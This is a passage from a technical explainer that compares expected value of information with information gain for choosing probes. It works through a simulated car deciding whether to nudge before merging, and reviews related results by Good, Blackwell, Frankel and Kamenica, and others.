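The usual source for this theorem is *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had challenged the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey is as correct as its chance given everything known about the race, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second. Good answered that someone who maximises expected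 utility expects to do at least as well by using the extra evidence, if it costs nothing.

Several people had reached similar results before Good, who acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer. They disclaimed priority for any particular formula, offering "better than even money that it has already appeared somewhere in print". L. J. Savage had already published a proof in 1954. Frank Ramsey wrote an even earlier one in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note published in 1990, sixty years after his death.

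In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two related arguments about a person who makes a series of bets. In the first, the person's probabilities match how often the events occur, and Torsell reads Hosiasson as showing that a better-informed bettor will in fact win at least as much. In the second, the probabilities are the bettor's own degrees of belief, and Hosiasson shows only that the bettor expects to win at least as much with more information.

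Good's theorem averages over people's reactions using the robot's own probabilities, so it applies to the payoff the robot expects, which a designer has to distinguish from the real average payoff. A free probe raises the real average only if the robot's model of how people react is accurate enough that its new choices are improvements. For instance, if holding drivers actually slowed half the time instead of a fifth, as the model assumes, a free nudge at p = 0.5 would lose the car 3 on average.

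The proof also assumes that the robot can ignore the result. If the gap closes while the car is nudging, merging ahead is no longer available and the first inequality can fail. The proof further assumes that observing doesn't change the world, so the nudge must not make a driver more or less willing to yield. The theorem covers a single decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff, so it doesn't cover cases where another driver behaves differently because the car is better informed.

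Even when all of these conditions hold, a free probe can lead to a worse outcome on a particular occasion. At p = 0.9, there is a 9% chance that the driver is willing to yield but doesn't slow for the nudge, and the car then gives up a merge worth 10. Information can also leave Howard's bidding company worse off on a particular bid. If the company learns that its cost will be 0, it should lower its bid from 1.25 to 1, but it would have earned more by bidding 1.25 if the lowest rival bid turns out to be 1.5.

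### What knowing other drivers was worth in simulation

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, estimated something close to the EVPI for a whole stretch of driving. The task was an earlier version of the freeway crossing that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used in 2020. The simulated car had to reach the far lane as quickly as possible without making any vehicle brake hard. Each other driver had eight hidden traits, including desired speed, following distance and politeness, with values between those of a timid and an aggressive driver.

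Sunberg and colleagues gave one planner every driver's true traits and had another assume that all drivers were average. The difference in their performance measures what knowing the traits could be worth. Two intermediate planners inferred the traits from how the other cars moved. One planned as if its most likely guess were correct, and the other planned with its whole belief, including its uncertainty. All four used versions of the same search method, which builds a tree of possible futures by simulating them. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each of several trade-offs between speed and hard braking.

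When the eight traits varied independently, the omniscient planner did far better than the one that assumed average drivers. It cut the time to reach the left lane by 9.0 seconds (50%) when both planners averaged 0.5 hard brakes per run, and cut hard brakes by 0.40 per run (50%) when both averaged 10 seconds to reach the lane.

The planner that used its whole belief closed about half of this gap, while the one that relied on its best guess did little better than assuming average drivers. Drivers spent most of their time near their desired speed, so that trait was easy to infer, but the traits that determined how they would react to the car were much harder. When a single level of aggressiveness fixed all eight traits, both planners that inferred traits closed the gap completely.

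These figures probably overstate the EVPI. The EVPI compares perfect knowledge with the best choice under the current belief, but the baseline planner ignored its uncertainty. Some of the 9 seconds may come from ignoring uncertainty, which a more careful planner could have avoided doing without learning anything about the drivers. However, the simulation could not produce a crash, because the car never considered actions that would lead to one and the other drivers always stopped in time. The figures therefore leave out any value from preventing collisions, which the −30 in the merge mostly represents.

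In the 2020 follow-up, Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each trade-off. The planner that used its whole belief typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%, compared with planners that assumed average drivers or treated temperament as noise. When traits were independent, it fell well short of the omniscient planner. Neither study measured the EVOI of any particular probe.

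Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested what happens when the planner's model is wrong. If the simulated drivers varied more widely than those in the model, the planner's performance fell, in absolute terms and relative to the omniscient planner. If they varied less widely, its performance suffered very little. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore suggest starting with a range of driver types wider than the true one. They note that the simulated drivers followed models developed for large-scale traffic flow, which may not describe individual drivers accurately.

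## Where the two criteria disagree

The nudge's information gain and EVOI don't rise and fall together as the starting belief changes. The last column of the table below gives the weight λ at which the information bonus would equal the EVOI.

| p before the nudge | Information gain (bits) | EVOI | λ that makes them equal (per bit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
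| 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.25 | 16.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

Between p = 0.2 and p = 0.75, information gain rises by a quarter, while the EVOI rises from zero to its maximum. If a designer set λ to 3.8 so that the bonus matched the nudge's value at p = 0.5, the bonus would be less than a quarter of the nudge's value at p = 0.75.

Suppose again that a nudge costs 1. With λ = 4, the bonus at p = 0.2 is 1.01, so the car makes a nudge that can't help it. With λ = 3, the bonus at p = 0.75 is 0.95, so the car skips a nudge that would leave it 4.25 better off after the cost.

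The bonus can differ from the EVOI and still lead to the right decision, as it does with λ = 3.5 at all four beliefs in the table, but no single λ works at every belief. With λ = 3.5, the car nudges whenever p is between about 0.24 and 0.79, although nudging has a positive net value only between 0.47 and 0.92. At p = 0.3 the car nudges and loses 1 with no benefit, and at p = 0.8 it doesn't nudge and misses a net gain of 3. The car avoids the useless nudge at p = 0.3 only if λ is below about 3.0, and it makes the worthwhile one at p = 0.9 only if λ is above about 6.1.

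The mismatch would be smaller if a wrong merge lost only 10. The decision threshold would then be 0.5, and both measures would peak at about the same belief. This is one reason the two rules often select the same action. But in driving, one kind of wrong guess is usually far worse than the other, which moves the threshold away from the point of greatest uncertainty.

### Answers that cannot change the choice

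At p = 0.2, the car plans to merge behind. If the driver slows, p rises to 0.53; otherwise it falls to 0.03. Both values are below 0.75, so the car merges behind either way.

The information gain of 0.25 bits comes entirely from the second reaction, in which the driver confirms the car's existing belief. If the driver slows, the car becomes less certain, and the entropy of its belief rises from 0.72 bits to almost 1, which reduces the gain. The bonus therefore rewards the car for becoming more certain about a plan it would have followed anyway.

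A bonus that shrinks as the car becomes more certain, like the one Wang and colleagues use, doesn't remove this problem. Their penalty depends on the variance of the estimate, which in the merge is 0.16 at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. But the nudge has an EVOI of 0 at p = 0.2 and 4 at p = 0.8.

The information bonus can help, however, because two nudges can achieve what one cannot, and the EVOI in the table is for one nudge. If the driver's reactions to separate nudges are independent, p rises from 0.2 to 0.84 when the driver slows twice, and the car should then merge ahead. The pair has an EVOI of 0.66. The car needs the second nudge only if the driver slows for the first, which happens 34% of the time, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty for each nudge is less than about 0.49. A car that calculates EVOI one nudge at a time would never nudge, whereas a car with an information bonus might.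 An exact solution of the POMDP would count the value of the whole sequence, so the fault is in looking only one probe ahead.

### Distinctions that do not matter to the task

Some uncertainty doesn't affect the car's choice, whatever probabilities it assigns. Suppose the car also assigns equal probability to the driver leaving the freeway at the next exit or the one after, and the merge will be over long before either. If the designer includes the exit in the hidden state, a probe that reveals it gains one bit, two and a half times as much as the nudge at p = 0.5, but its EVOI is 0 because the exit doesn't affect how the car should merge.

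The designer can fix this by leaving the exit out of the hidden state. This is harder when the hidden state is a set of continuous parameters, because the designer may not know in advance which differences in their values matter. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, studied a simulated car that learns how a user wants it to drive. The user compares pairs of paths, and the car infers the weights the user puts on features of a path. They sampled 3,000 sets of weights at random and measured how far each was from the user's true weights, and how much worse the resulting path was by the user's standards. The errors in the weights were spread out evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few clusters because many different weights led to the same best path. This happened even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously. A car that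 chooses questions to pin down the weights will therefore ask some that distinguish between users who want the same path.

Wilde and Smith had previously grouped all the weights that share a best path and asked questions that ruled out as many groups as possible. In some cases, every available question affected only a few groups, so learning was slow. In the 2020 paper, they instead show the user two paths, each of which would be a serious mistake if the other were the right one. In their simulations, the car learned the desired behavior in fewer questions than with information gain.

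Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, tested the same idea more widely. Their method lets the designer specify what it means for two reward functions to be similar, for instance that they rank the same behaviors in the same order, and chooses questions that are expected to leave the remaining candidates as similar as possible. They compared it with information gain in three settings, all with simulated human answers:

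- a synthetic problem with 15 features, in which the learned reward had to work on a different range of behaviors
- a robot arm that learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, using comparisons made with one model of arm for a reward that a different model would use
- a measure of writing quality learned from comments on a veterinary forum and applied to a philosophy forum

Their method did better than information gain in all three. Some of the advantage probably comes from extra information, because they gave their own method examples of where the reward would be used, which the information-gain method could not use. Oddly, on the forums, choosing questions to improve one measure of similarity did worse on that measure than choosing them to improve another. Ellis and colleagues suspect this is because the method picks questions one at a time, the same weakness that makes a single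 nudge at p = 0.2 look worthless.

For some problems, the waste can be stated as a theorem. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) consider an experimenter who will use the result to choose the lowest-cost plan that meets certain safety limits. They assume that the limits depend on only some directions in the space of unknown parameters, and that a linear projection picks out those directions. They prove that if a change to the experiment gains information only in the other directions, the expected cost of the final plan stays the same to a first approximation. In tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and setting drug doses, they found that a much wider range of experiments was close to optimal for the decision than information gain suggested. An experimenter who maximises information gain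 may therefore work hard to find the single best design when many others would lead to equally good decisions.

Information gain is still a sensible criterion when the designer's goal is knowledge. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this goal from imitation. A system that only has to imitate an expert doesn't need exact rewards for states it has already learned to avoid, but a researcher using the same method to understand an animal's behavior or a person's preferences may want them. Information gain about the reward would also suit a car that expected to meet the same driver again in unknown circumstances, though the merging car will probably never see this driver again.

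### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Information gain can rank probes in the wrong order even if every answer could change the robot's choice and the hidden state contains nothing irrelevant. This is because entropy does not depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. The merging car, for example, loses 30 if it mistakes a holding driver for a yielding one, but only misses a gain of 10 if it makes the opposite mistake.

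Consider two gentler versions of the nudge at p = 0.5. Fewer drivers of either kind slow for them.

| Nudge | Yielding driver slows | Holding driver slows | Information gain (bits) | EVOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Gentle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Very gentle | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.7 |

The original and the gentle nudge have exactly the same information gain because their error rates are swapped. The original rarely misses a yielding driver, and the gentle nudge rarely produces a false sign of yielding. The gentle nudge has the higher value of information here because it prevents the more serious mistake.

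The very gentle nudge has the lowest information gain and the highest EVOI. It misses 40% of yielding drivers, which lowers the car's average reward by 2. But holding drivers hardly ever slow for it, so bad merges lower the average reward by only 0.3, compared with 3 for the original nudge. If all three nudges carried the same penalty, a car that maximised information gain would never choose the best one, whatever the value of λ.

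### Bits and units of payoff

The simplest cause of disagreement is that bits and payoffs are different units, so λ has to grow in proportion to the payoffs. A designer can rescale λ this way, at least if all the payoffs change together. The other causes remain after any rescaling. With the same payoffs, the right λ is 0 at p = 0.2 and 16.6 at p = 0.75.

### Information sufficiency

Geary and colleagues propose that any bonus for exploration should shrink as further information stops being useful to the car. They call this property information sufficiency and show with a small example that information gain lacks it.

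The unknown in the example is the driver's altruism α, the weight that the driver puts on the car's reward as opposed to the driver's own. The driver sees what the car does and picks the response that maximises

(1 − α) × driver's reward + α × car's reward.

The car has two actions, assertive and mild. The car's reward for the assertive action is 5 if the driver gives way and −2 otherwise. Its reward for the mild action is 1 if the driver gives way and 0 otherwise. In both cases the driver's own reward is −4 for giving way and 1 for not doing so. The driver responds to the assertive action by comparing −4(1 − α) + 5α with (1 − α) − 2α, and gives way if α is above 5/12. The driver gives way to the mild action only if α is above 5/6, because giving way then benefits the car less.

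At first the car considers every α from 0 to 1 equally likely. It takes the assertive action and the driver gives way, so α must be above 5/12. The car now knows it can get 5, the highest reward in the example, by repeating that action, so learning more about α can't help it. Yet the information gain from the mild action has risen from 0.45 to 0.60 nats, because the mild action tests whether α is above 5/6, which divides the remaining range more evenly than the original one.

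The expected reward is now 5 for the assertive action and 0.29 for the mild one, so the car would switch to the mild action only if λ were above about 7.9 per nat. With λ = 1, which Geary and colleagues use in their simulations, the useless bonus does no harm in this example, but it could if the rewards were smaller or closer together.

### Testing expected reward gain

As a replacement, Geary and colleagues propose "expected reward gain". Let F(b) be the sum, over all the car's actions, of the reward that the car expects from each under belief b. The bonus is

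λ × |F(new belief) − F(old belief)|,

averaged over the driver's possible responses. It is in units of reward, so it grows when the rewards do, and the designer no longer needs λ to convert nats into payoff.

The table compares the two bonuses, as Geary and colleagues calculated them, with the EVOI that follows from the same rewards. Like the earlier EVOI figures, these exclude any reward the car gains or loses while gathering information.

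| Possible values of α | Action that reveals something | Information gain (nats) | Expected reward gain | EVOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | Assertive | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.83 |
| 0 to 1 | Mild | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5/12 to 1 | Assertive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/12 to 1 | Mild | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |

Expected reward gain moves in the right direction. It falls from 1.25 to 0.41 for the mild action once the car has learned enough, while information gain rises. But expected reward gain should be 0 from the start, because nothing the car could learn from the mild action would change its choice. Even if α turned out to be below 5/6, the assertive action would still have an expected reward of 1.5, against 0 for the mild one.

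The 0.41 comes from changes in the car's estimate of the reward for the mild action, which it will not take. With probability 2/7, the car learns that α is above 5/6, and the estimate rises from 2/7 to 1. With probability 5/7, it learns that α is not above 5/6, and the estimate falls to 0. The average size of these changes is 20/49, or 0.41. Even at 1, the estimate is far below the assertive action's reward of 5.

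Summing over actions causes this problem and is also why the formula needs an absolute value. The car's updated beliefs average out to its current belief, so the expected change in a sum of expected rewards is always zero. Taking the absolute value makes the bonus positive, but the bonus then counts every revision, up or down, for both good and bad actions. EVOI takes the expected reward of the best action after each response and then averages over responses, so it needs no absolute value. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) takes this approach with "decision utility gain", the improvement in the expected utility of the best decision.

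### Two simulated lane changes

Geary and colleagues then tested both bonuses, with λ = 1, in a simulated lane change. The car can merge ahead, merge behind, or explore by indicating or nudging towards the lane. These are the car's rewards.

| Car's action | Driver gives way | Driver stays ahead | Driver gives way if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge ahead | 3 | −10 | α is above 5/18 |
| Merge behind | 0 | 1 | never |
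| Explore | 2 | −1 | α is above 1/2 |

If every α is equally likely, the expected reward is −0.61 for merging ahead, 1 for merging behind, and 0.5 for exploring. Suppose that exploring reveals whether α is above 1/2. Half the time it is, and the car can merge ahead for a reward of 3. Otherwise, the car should merge behind for 1, because merging ahead would lose 4.2 on average. The expected reward after exploring is therefore 2, compared with 1 for merging behind straight away, so the EVOI of exploring is 1.0. Learning α exactly would be worth 1.44. Exploring gives up 0.5 in immediate reward compared with merging behind, which is less than its EVOI, so the car should explore.

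With the information-gain bonus, the car explores, but only by a small margin. Exploring gains 0.69 nats, which brings its total to 1.19, compared with 1 for merging behind. If the bonus weight λ were below 0.72, the car would not explore.

In the simulation, the car had to infer the driver's decision from how the other vehicle moved, and it replanned every 0.2 seconds. In one run the driver was very altruistic (α = 0.9) and would have let the car in. The car with the information-gain bonus explored, the driver slowed, and the car was briefly in front, but it then merged behind. Every driver responds to merging behind in the same way, so from then on the car learned nothing that could have corrected the mistake. The car with the expected-reward-gain bonus explored for longer and merged ahead. So an information bonus can also make a car stop probing too early, as it did in the merge at p =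 0.75 with λ = 3.

Geary and colleagues explain that the bonus for exploring fell as the car learned, and that the expected reward for exploring did not rise enough to make up for it. This is hard to reproduce from the rewards in the table. If exploring reveals whether α is above 1/2, its total rises as the car becomes more confident that α is above 1/2, and drops below 1 only if the car assigns this a probability under about 0.44. Perhaps the driver's first movements wrongly suggested that α was below 1/2, or the simulation calculated the bonus differently.

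Under EVOI, the car should keep exploring until that probability falls to 0.40, which is close to 0.44. The gap is much larger if the car can use the answer repeatedly. If it collected the reward for its chosen action ten times, exploring would be worthwhile down to a probability of about 0.09. The information bonus would be the same in both cases.

In the other run α was 0.2, so the driver would never give way and the car's best choice was to merge behind. The car with the information-gain bonus explored, concluded that α was below 1/2, and merged behind. The car with the expected-reward-gain bonus reached the same conclusion but tried to merge ahead, in case α was between 5/18 and 1/2. When the driver didn't give way, the car went back to exploring and then merged behind.

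Geary and colleagues count this as an advantage, since only their bonus led the car to rule out every chance of the best outcome, but the rewards suggest it isn't one. Once the car knows that α is below 1/2, finding out whether it is above 5/18 has an EVOI of 0.89. Finding out by merging ahead gives up 5.2 in expected reward compared with merging behind. The car tried it because the information's expected reward gain is 6.4, about seven times its EVOI. The simulated car could back out of the attempt, so the actual loss may have been smaller than the table implies, but Geary and colleagues chose the −10 because they consider it reckless to merge ahead of a driver who isn't giving way.

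The same overvaluation nearly changes the car's first move. With λ = 1, exploring scores 5.6 in total and merging ahead scores 5.4. If λ were above about 1.2, the car would merge ahead before learning anything about the driver, with a 28% chance of losing 10.

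## How the two measures are related

Information gain is the EVOI for an agent whose only task is to report its belief and who receives a higher reward when the report turns out to be accurate. It ignores the payoffs of what the robot does afterwards, which EVOI normally depends on, so a designer who chooses probes by information gain is choosing them for the reporting task.

### Earning a reward for a forecast

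Suppose the car doesn't merge and only announces a probability q that the driver yields. When the driver's type is revealed, the car gets a logarithmic score of log₂ q for a yielding driver and log₂(1 − q) for a holding one. The score is never positive. It is 0 if the forecast gave the truth a probability of 1, −1 if it gave 0.5, and minus infinity if it gave 0.

A car with belief p expects to earn

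p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p, so the car does best to announce what it really believes. If p is 0.82, for instance, announcing 0.82 earns −0.68 on average, while claiming 0.95 earns −0.84. With q = p, the expected score is exactly minus the entropy of the belief.

The rest follows from the definition of EVOI. Before a probe, the best the car can expect is −H(b). After reaction o, it can expect −H(b_o), where b_o is the new belief. The EVOI is the average improvement,

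H(b) − E_o[H(b_o)],

and that is the definition of information gain. For the nudge at p = 0.5, the expected score rises from −1 to −0.60, so the nudge is worth 0.40 to a forecaster. The EVPI in this task is the entropy itself, or 1 bit at p = 0.5.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, trace the score to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later wrote the note on free information. They trace its connection with entropy to a 1956 paper by Kelly. They also mention a second task that leads to entropy, designing a code for reporting the hidden state in the shortest average message.

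A forecaster has a different best announcement for every belief, so any reaction that moves p changes what the forecaster does. The merging car has only two actions, and each is best for a wide range of beliefs. The nudge at p = 0.2 is therefore useful only to the forecaster.

### Every measure of uncertainty has a task behind it

DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, did not fix a single measure of uncertainty. He let it be a non-negative function of the experimenter's belief and defined the information in an experiment as the expected decrease in that function. He thought the choice of function should depend on how the knowledge will be used. If the experimenter can list the available actions and their losses, the function should presumably be derived from those losses.

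For the merge, the EVPI is 10p when p is at or below 0.75 and 30(1 − p) above that. The EVOI of a probe is the expected fall in the EVPI, just as information gain is the expected fall in entropy. At p = 0.5 the EVPI is 5. It rises to 5.45 if the driver slows after the nudge and falls to 1.11 if not. The expected EVPI after the nudge is 3.5, so the EVOI is 1.5. Plotted against p, the EVPI rises in a straight line to a peak at the decision threshold of 0.75 and then falls more steeply, while entropy is a symmetrical curve that peaks at 0.5.

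Frankel and Kamenica state that a function of the belief is the EVPI of some task if and only if it is zero whenever the agent is certain and is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. They present this as essentially a restatement of a known result. Concavity keeps the expected fall in the function from being negative, because the possible new beliefs average out to the old one.

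Entropy passes both tests, and so do many alternatives. Variance, for example, is the EVPI of estimating a number when the penalty is the squared error. The fading penalty that Wang and colleagues used, variance / (1 + variance), also passes both tests when there are two kinds of driver. A designer who uses any of these measures as a bonus is therefore also choosing a task, perhaps without knowing which one.

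Frankel and Kamenica also consider functions that score a single piece of news by the beliefs before and after it. They prove that no distance between beliefs can be the value of information in any task. At least when there are two kinds of driver, this rules out the expected reward gain that Geary and colleagues proposed, because the bonus is proportional to how far p moves.

Rewarding the car for how far p moves favors learning in stages. At p = 0.5, a perfect probe moves p by 0.5. If the car nudges first and then makes the perfect probe, p moves by 0.35 on average and then by another 0.25, for a total of 0.60. The car ends up knowing the same thing but gets a fifth more reward for learning it in two steps. Frankel and Kamenica find the same problem in markets for information. If a buyer pays according to a distance between beliefs, the seller can gain by holding back some of what it knows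 and revealing it later. If the payments match the value of information in some task, the seller never gains by delaying.

### The decisions that entropy adds together

When the hidden state has two values, Frankel and Kamenica can say exactly which decisions a measure of uncertainty stands for. They show that every task is equivalent to a collection of simple decisions, each with two actions and one threshold r. The merge is a single simple decision, with r = 0.75. Entropy corresponds to a collection with every threshold between 0 and 1, in which the decision at threshold r has weight

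1 / [r(1 − r)].

In each decision here, the gain from a right choice and the loss from a wrong one sum to 1. A probe's information gain, measured in nats, is the weighted sum of its expected values of information for all these decisions.

This also explains why the nudge at p = 0.2 has information gain but no value for the merge. After the nudge, p is either 0.53 or 0.03, so the reaction can change any decision with a threshold between the two. For example, if a right merge gained 30 and a wrong one lost 10, the threshold would be 0.25 and the nudge would be worth 3.8. Information gain includes the nudge's value for decisions like that one, even though the car doesn't have to make any of them.

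The weights are also very uneven. They are lowest at r = 0.5, where the weight is 4, and rise to 5.3 at r = 0.75 and 101 at r = 0.99. So entropy gives a lot of weight to decisions in which one mistake is much worse than the other.

The ratio of loss to gain in a decision equals r / (1 − r), and entropy gives the same total weight to decisions with ratios between 1 and 3 as to those with ratios between 3 and 9, or between 9 and 27. This weighting is a reasonable starting point for a designer who has no idea how lopsided the stakes will be. A designer who considers every threshold equally likely should use variance. A designer who knows that the threshold is 0.75 does not need to average over thresholds.

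### Probes that are better for every task

Sometimes one probe is at least as good as another by both measures, whatever the task. Suppose fog makes the car misread the driver's reaction one time in ten. A yielding driver then appears to slow with probability 0.82 instead of 0.9, and a holding driver with probability 0.26 instead of 0.2. At p = 0.5, the information gain of the nudge falls from 0.40 bits to 0.24, and its EVOI falls from 1.5 to 0.2.

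Fog could not raise either measure, because a car with a clear view could add the same kind of random error to its observations and then act as the car in the fog would. The car with the clear view can therefore do at least as well in any task, including merging and forecasting. More generally, if the result of one probe is a noisy copy of the result of another, both value of information and information gain rank the clearer probe at least as high, for every starting belief. The statistician David Blackwell studied this way of comparing experiments in 1951.

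Blackwell also proved the converse, that if neither probe's result is a noisy copy of the other's, each probe is better for some task. The original nudge and the gentle one are such a pair, because adding noise cannot turn the original's response rates (0.9 for yielding drivers and 0.2 for holding ones) into the gentle one's (0.8 and 0.1), or the reverse. The gentle nudge is worth more in the merge at p = 0.5, but the original would be worth more if a right merge gained 30 and a wrong one lost 10.

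Even when uncertainty is measured by entropy, which of two probes is more informative can depend on the starting belief. In *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, Feldman counts one experiment as at least as informative as another only if it leaves no more expected uncertainty at every starting belief. Each concave measure of uncertainty gives its own ordering, which can leave some pairs unranked. By entropy, the original nudge gains more information than the gentle one at p = 0.8 (0.28 bits against 0.25), but less at p = 0.2.

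Blackwell's condition covers improvements such as a better sensor or a longer look at the same reaction. It probably doesn't cover most choices between maneuvers, such as nudging sideways or braking, because drivers respond to them differently.

### How much value a given amount of information can have

A probe with no information gain never changes the belief, so its EVOI is zero. More generally, the EVOI can't be large if the information gain is very small:

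EVOI ≤ Δ × √(I/2).

Here I is the information gain in nats, and Δ is the largest difference between any single action's best and worst payoffs across the hidden states.

To see why, write V(b) for the expected payoff of the best action under belief b, and let a_o be the best action after reaction o. Under the old belief, a_o was worth at most V(b). So the improvement from V(b) to V(b_o) is no more than the change in the expected payoff of a_o as the belief moves from b to b_o. Since the payoff of a_o varies by at most Δ,

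V(b_o) − V(b) ≤ Δ × (distance from b to b_o),

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. With two kinds of driver, it is simply the change in p.

Pinsker's inequality implies that this distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one, in nats. Averaged over reactions, V(b_o) − V(b) is the EVOI and D is the information gain. The average of √(D/2) is at most the square root of half the information gain, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

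In the merge example, Δ is 40, the difference between the two possible rewards for merging ahead, 10 and −30. At p = 0.5, the nudge provides 0.275 nats of information, so its EVOI is at most 14.8. This bound is about ten times the true EVOI of 1.5.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the step that uses Δ. The nudge moves p by 0.35 on average, which gives 40 × 0.35 = 14. Half of that, 7, comes from the case where the driver doesn't slow, but the car then merges behind for a payoff of 0 that doesn't depend on the driver. Another 5.5 comes from raising the expected payoff of merging ahead from −10 to 0, which gains nothing because the car could already get 0 by merging behind. Subtracting both amounts from 14 leaves 1.5.

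The bound is not much use for choosing probes. At p = 0.5, the EVPI of 5 sets a lower limit on a probe's value than the bound does, unless the probe yields less than 0.045 bits. The bound rules out a nudge that costs 1 only if the nudge yields less than 0.002 bits.

However, even very weak evidence has some value at the decision threshold, so the square root isn't just an artefact of the proof. For example, suppose yielding drivers slow in response to a probe with probability 0.55 and holding drivers with probability 0.45. At p = 0.75, this probe gains only 0.005 bits, almost sixty times less than the original nudge's 0.32, but its EVOI of 0.75 is only seven times smaller than the nudge's 5.25.

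There is no bound in the other direction, because a probe can yield one bit of information and still have zero value, as in the example of the driver's choice of exit.

### Two nudges at p = 0.35

The two measures agree even less once the car can probe more than once. At p = 0.35, a single nudge has no value of information, because p rises only to 0.71 if the driver slows. Merging ahead is justified only if the evidence multiplies the odds of yielding by at least 5.6, and slowing once multiplies them by 4.5.

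Slowing twice multiplies them by about 20. If the driver's reactions to separate nudges are independent once the driver's type is fixed, p rises to 0.92 after two slow responses and the car should merge ahead. Any other pair of reactions leaves p below the threshold. The two nudges together are worth

0.35 × 0.9² × 10 − 0.65 × 0.2² × 30 ≈ 2.06.

Suppose each nudge carries a penalty of 1. The car should make the second nudge only if the driver slows for the first, which happens 44.5% of the time, so the average penalty is 1.445 and the plan's net value is about 0.61. A third nudge, made only if the driver slows for the first two, would add 0.34 in value and 0.31 in average penalty, so it is barely worth making.

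| Number of nudges at p = 0.35 | Total information gain (bits) | Total EVOI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.40 |

Each nudge here adds less information than the one before, but the second adds far more expected value of information (EVOI) than the first or third.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. They showed that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information does have value, its marginal value must therefore increase over some range. The weak probe at p = 0.75 is an exception because the car is indifferent there between merging ahead and merging behind, so even the slightest evidence can change its choice.

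### Choosing probes one at a time

Planners often choose probes greedily, picking the best next probe, observing the result and picking again. This works well if probes have diminishing returns. A greedy planner that scores probes by EVOI never probes at p = 0.35, because the first nudge scores zero and has a cost.

A measure is submodular if an extra observation always adds at least as much to a small set of observations as to a larger set that contains it. If the measure also starts at zero and never falls as observations are added, a greedy choice of, say, five observations achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best five would achieve. Krause and Guestrin (2012) prove in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that information gain is submodular if the observations are independent of each other given the hidden state. They also prove that no efficient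 algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless P = NP.

Their counterexample shows why that condition matters. In effect, it has two fair coins, and the hidden state is whether they match. Seeing one coin gives no information about the state, but seeing both determines it. In the merge, the condition means that a driver's reaction to the second nudge depends on the driver's type but not on what happened at the first. It would fail if some drivers became annoyed after the first nudge and stopped cooperating.

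EVOI isn't submodular even when the condition holds. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an example much like the two nudges. An agent has to label something as one of two equally likely types. A correct label gains 1, a wrong one loses 3, and declining to answer gains 0. The agent can make two independent observations, each correct with probability 0.75. Acting on one observation gains nothing on average, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. Acting only when both agree gains 0.375 on average. They explain that an agent may need several observations before it changes its action.

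The 63% guarantee applies to a set of observations that the planner fixes in advance. It is less relevant to a robot that keeps probing until it knows what to do. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that greedy planners can do badly at this, whether they maximize value of information or information gain.

In one of their examples, there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, and the agent should take one action if hypothesis 100 is true and another action otherwise. Each test reveals whether one particular hypothesis is true, so the agent needs to run only test 100. But a planner that maximises information about the hypothesis rates all 100 tests equally, so it may run about 50 of them on average before it finishes.

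Measuring information about the right action instead of the exact hypothesis does not always fix the problem. Golovin and colleagues show that it can require more tests than the optimum, by a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of hypotheses. Tests that are independent given the exact hypothesis may not be independent given the right action, so they can behave like the two coins.

Greedy information gain can also do badly when early evidence is misleading. Kulick, Lieck and Toussaint (2015), in *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering*, describe a run in which a learner chose between two models of a curve. The first two data points favored the wrong model, which reached a probability of about 90%. The learner then preferred to sample close to the points it already had. Evidence for the right model would have raised entropy at first, so the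 criterion favored queries likely to confirm the mistake.

Kulick and colleagues propose a criterion that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. It rewards large changes of belief in either direction, and they report that it recovers faster. By Frankel and Kamenica's test, it isn't the value of information in any task, so it seems best understood as a remedy for greedy search.

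### Stopping once the action is settled

Decision-region methods are designed to keep the diminishing returns of information gain while ignoring distinctions that don't affect the robot's choice. They group hypotheses by which action would succeed, and stop testing as soon as one action would succeed under every remaining hypothesis.

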